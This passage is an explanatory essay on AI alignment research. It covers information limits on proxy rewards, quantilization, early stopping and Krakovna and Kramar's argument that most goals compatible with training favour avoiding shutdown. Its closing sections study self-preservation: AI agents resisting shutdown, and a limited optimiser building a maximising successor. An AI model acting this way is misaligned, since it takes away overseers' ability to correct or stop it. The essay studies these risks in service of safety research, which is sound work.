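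A short paragraph of text could hold 2,300 bits, and a designer could supply them by comparing 2,300 pairs of outcomes, if each answer conveyed a full bit. At an attainability of one in a million, the requirement is 2.3 million bits, far more than 100,000 comparisons could provide. Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be astronomical for very capable agents in complex environments, but this depends on p being extremely small. The theorem also gives only a minimum, so a proxy that meets it may still be unsafe.

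### Does a family of candidates escape the bound?

Averaging the candidate scores gives each outcome a single number, as does taking the lowest score or applying any curve or threshold to one outcome at a time. Each of these rules produces a single reward function, so the theorem covers them all.

A minimum over expected returns is different, because it scores a whole lottery of outcomes and no reward for single outcomes reproduces it. The theorem does not mention such rules, but a step in its proof extends to them:

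1. Take everything that the family reveals about the true reward, and calculate the expected true reward of each outcome.
2. These expectations form a single reward function, which carries no more information than the family does.
3. An agent that maximises this function gets at least as much true reward, on average, as an agent that uses any other rule to choose among the attainable lotteries on the basis of the same family.

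Maximin therefore also falls below the threshold if the whole family of candidates carries too few bits. Extra candidates help only if they add information about the true reward. A hundred candidates with 100 bits each carry at most 10,000 bits in total, and fewer if their information overlaps. The number of bits required grows in proportion to 1/p.

The argument does not cover rules that refer to a policy as well as outcomes, such as a penalty for departing from a reference policy or from doing nothing. People have already shaped the world to suit themselves, so an agent that stays close to familiar behaviour benefits from information about what they want that nobody had to write down.

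### Are the rewards of different outcomes independent?

The least realistic assumption is that knowing the true reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other. Under this assumption, an agent that learned that a clean kitchen is good could infer nothing about a kitchen with one more clean plate. Human preferences have far more structure than this. Even in Marklund and colleagues' picture of the space of outcomes, neighbouring outcomes have similar rewards.

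Structure in the rewards can greatly reduce the information required. If outcomes came in groups of 100 with identical rewards, the top thousand outcomes would make up only ten groups, and the minimum in the example would fall from about 2,300 bits to about 23. But the agent has to know which outcomes belong to which group. A reward model that generalises well from kitchens to other kitchens may generalise badly to outcomes unlike anything in its training data, and those are the outcomes an agent can reach as it becomes more capable. The theorem is best read as showing what happens where generalisation fails. It does not determine how often that happens, which depends on the particular reward model.

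The assumption that the designer fixes the proxy in advance also matters. Marklund and colleagues suggest that designers keep updating it by giving feedback on what the agent does and answering its questions. Suppose that one outcome in a hundred is good and the rest are worthless. An agent that already knew which outcomes were attainable could describe them to a person one at a time, and 69 descriptions would give an even chance of finding a good one. That number does not grow as p shrinks, as long as there are enough attainable outcomes to describe. However, the agent would have to remain willing to ask, and people would have to judge strange outcomes correctly from a description.

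### Holding capability down

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) separates the problem of specifying the right objective from that of avoiding harm when the objective does not quite match the designer's intent. Limiting how hard the agent optimises is one way to address the second problem.

Marklund and colleagues prove that a limited agent can be useful as well as safe. Their agent maximises λ times its proxy return, minus a penalty for moving away from the best policies that someone could choose knowing nothing about the environment or the true reward. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy within that limit and some positive λ make the agent do better on average than those policies. The only condition is that some of those policies may in fact be better than others. The proof uses a proxy that is mostly random noise plus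 a trace of the true reward. A slight push towards this proxy helps on average because the noise pushes equally in all directions. The theorem does not give the size of the improvement or a way to find λ.

Quantilization is a simple way to limit optimisation. A quantilizer ranks its possible plans by the proxy and picks one at random from the top share q, instead of always taking the top-ranked one. Suppose there are 1,000 plans, and the top-ranked one exploits an error in the proxy and has a true value of −100. The next 99 are good plans with a true value of 10 each, and the remaining 900 are ordinary plans with a true value of 5 each.

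| Share of plans the agent picks from | Average true value |
|---|---|
| All of them | 5.4 |
| Top 20% | 7.0 |
| Top 10% | 8.9 |
| Top 5% | 7.8 |
| Top 1% | −1.0 |
| The best plan only | −100 |

A quantilizer that picks from the top share q of plans makes any plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the original distribution. If plans from that distribution cause an average harm of c, the quantilizer causes at most c/q on average. This guarantee holds however well the agent searches, but only if it chooses whole plans. An agent that picked each of ten successive actions from the top tenth could make a harmful sequence up to ten billion times as likely.

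*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, a forum post, proposes choosing q from evidence about the proxy. The agent has a probability distribution over utility functions (a weighted family of candidates), and the designer measures how well this distribution predicts people's judgements of ordinary behaviour. The better the predictions, the harder the agent may optimise. The best policy under one measure of reliability is exactly a quantilizer, but under the measure used in the post it sometimes also avoids the plans with the highest scores, because their estimated scores are too noisy.

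The post acknowledges several weaknesses. A measure of reliability gives almost no information about situations that never occur in the data. Strong optimisation would need very high certainty about what people value, so users would be tempted to bypass the limit. A quantilizer might also build a successor that maximises. The post tentatively suggests preventing this by adding attainable utility preservation, so that the agent loses reward for gaining much more power than expected.

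Almost any penalty on a policy guards against some worst-case family of rewards, so a commenter on the post argued that what matters is whether that family resembles the mistakes the designer has reason to fear.

### Stopping before any candidate loses

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) limit optimisation by ending training early. To measure how often this would be useful, they first drew pairs of random reward functions in gridworlds and other small environments, mixed them to create proxies at different distances from the true reward, and trained agents under increasing optimisation pressure. The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments.

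The explanation is geometric. A policy's visit frequencies are a point in a many-sided solid that contains every possible behaviour, and each reward function is a direction in that space. Training first moves the point in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Eventually the point reaches a face of the solid, where the visit frequency of some state has fallen to zero and cannot go lower, so it has to turn and continue along the face. Each turn takes it further from the proxy's direction, and possibly away from the true reward.

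Suppose the designer knows that the true reward lies within 30 degrees of the proxy. Every reward function within that angle is a candidate. As long as training moves the policy in a direction within 60 degrees of the proxy, that direction is within 90 degrees of every candidate, so the return doesn't fall under any of them. Beyond 60 degrees, the return starts to fall under at least one candidate, and training should stop. For an angle θ, training should stop when the gain in proxy return per unit of movement drops below sin θ times the size of the proxy reward. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, among the policies training passes through, the one where this rule stops has the highest worst-case return over the candidates.

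In the experiments, the rule prevented the fall every time. It also lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the kind and size of environment, because it stops training as soon as the reward under any one candidate would fall, even if it would still rise under most of the others. The losses were smaller when θ was small. If the designer overestimates θ, training stops earlier than necessary but the protection holds, whereas if the designer underestimates it, the agent may do as badly as one without the rule.

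Quantilization and early stopping both replace a long list of candidate reward functions with a number for how far to trust the proxy. Quantilization requires a source of plans that rarely cause harm, such as human behaviour, and early stopping requires an upper limit on the proxy's error. The designer has to estimate the number from familiar situations. The protection can last as agents become more capable, but only because the agent does not use all of its capability. In the soft-optimisation post's very rough comparison, a quantilizer that picks from the top thousandth of human plans is about as capable as the best person in a thousand. Developers who want an agent to do what no person can do would have to let it use more of its capability.

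### Does a trained agent adopt the family at all?

So far we have assumed that the agent pursues whatever its designers reward. But a trained network may have learned to pursue something else that produced the same behaviour in training. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the agent's actions in training were the best available. In CoinRun, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the end of the level.

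They ask what an agent with a goal from this set would do in a new situation, where it can either shut down or carry on:

1. No state from training is reachable from the new situation, so training places no limit on the rewards there.
2. Take any compatible goal under which shutting down is best. The shutdown state must have a high reward, since the agent visits it only once.
3. Swap that reward with the reward of some state that the agent could keep returning to. The new goal fits the training data equally well, but now the agent does better to avoid shutdown and collect the high reward repeatedly.
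4. If there are n such states, each goal that favours shutdown corresponds to n others that don't.

At least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals therefore favour avoiding shutdown. This fraction is 90 per cent when n is 9 and 99 per cent when n is 99. The number n rises as the agent gives more weight to the distant future.

This argument applies however the designers calculated the training reward. Whether they used one reward function or the minimum of a hundred, the rewards of unvisited states would be free to vary. A larger family of reward functions does rule out the goals that would have led to worse behaviour in training. But an agent that did acceptably on every candidate in training may have learned to aim for acceptable results on all of them, or to pursue a single goal that happened to produce the same behaviour.

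Krakovna and Kramar list the strong assumptions that the result needs. The agent must have learned a goal drawn at random from the compatible set. Real training probably favours some goals over others, perhaps simpler ones, and these might be better or worse than a random draw. Rewards also cannot be negative, since an agent that expected only negative rewards from continuing might prefer to shut down. The new situation must be cut off from everything in training, so the result would not apply to a shutdown request that the agent had met in training.

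This also limits how far the result of the off-switch game applies. The robot in that game lets people switch it off because it believes that it does not know the right reward and that their decisions are evidence about that reward. Training on many reward functions does not by itself produce either belief. Designers could build both beliefs into an agent that explicitly calculates with probabilities, but they would have to test whether a trained network behaves as if it held them, including in situations it was not trained on.
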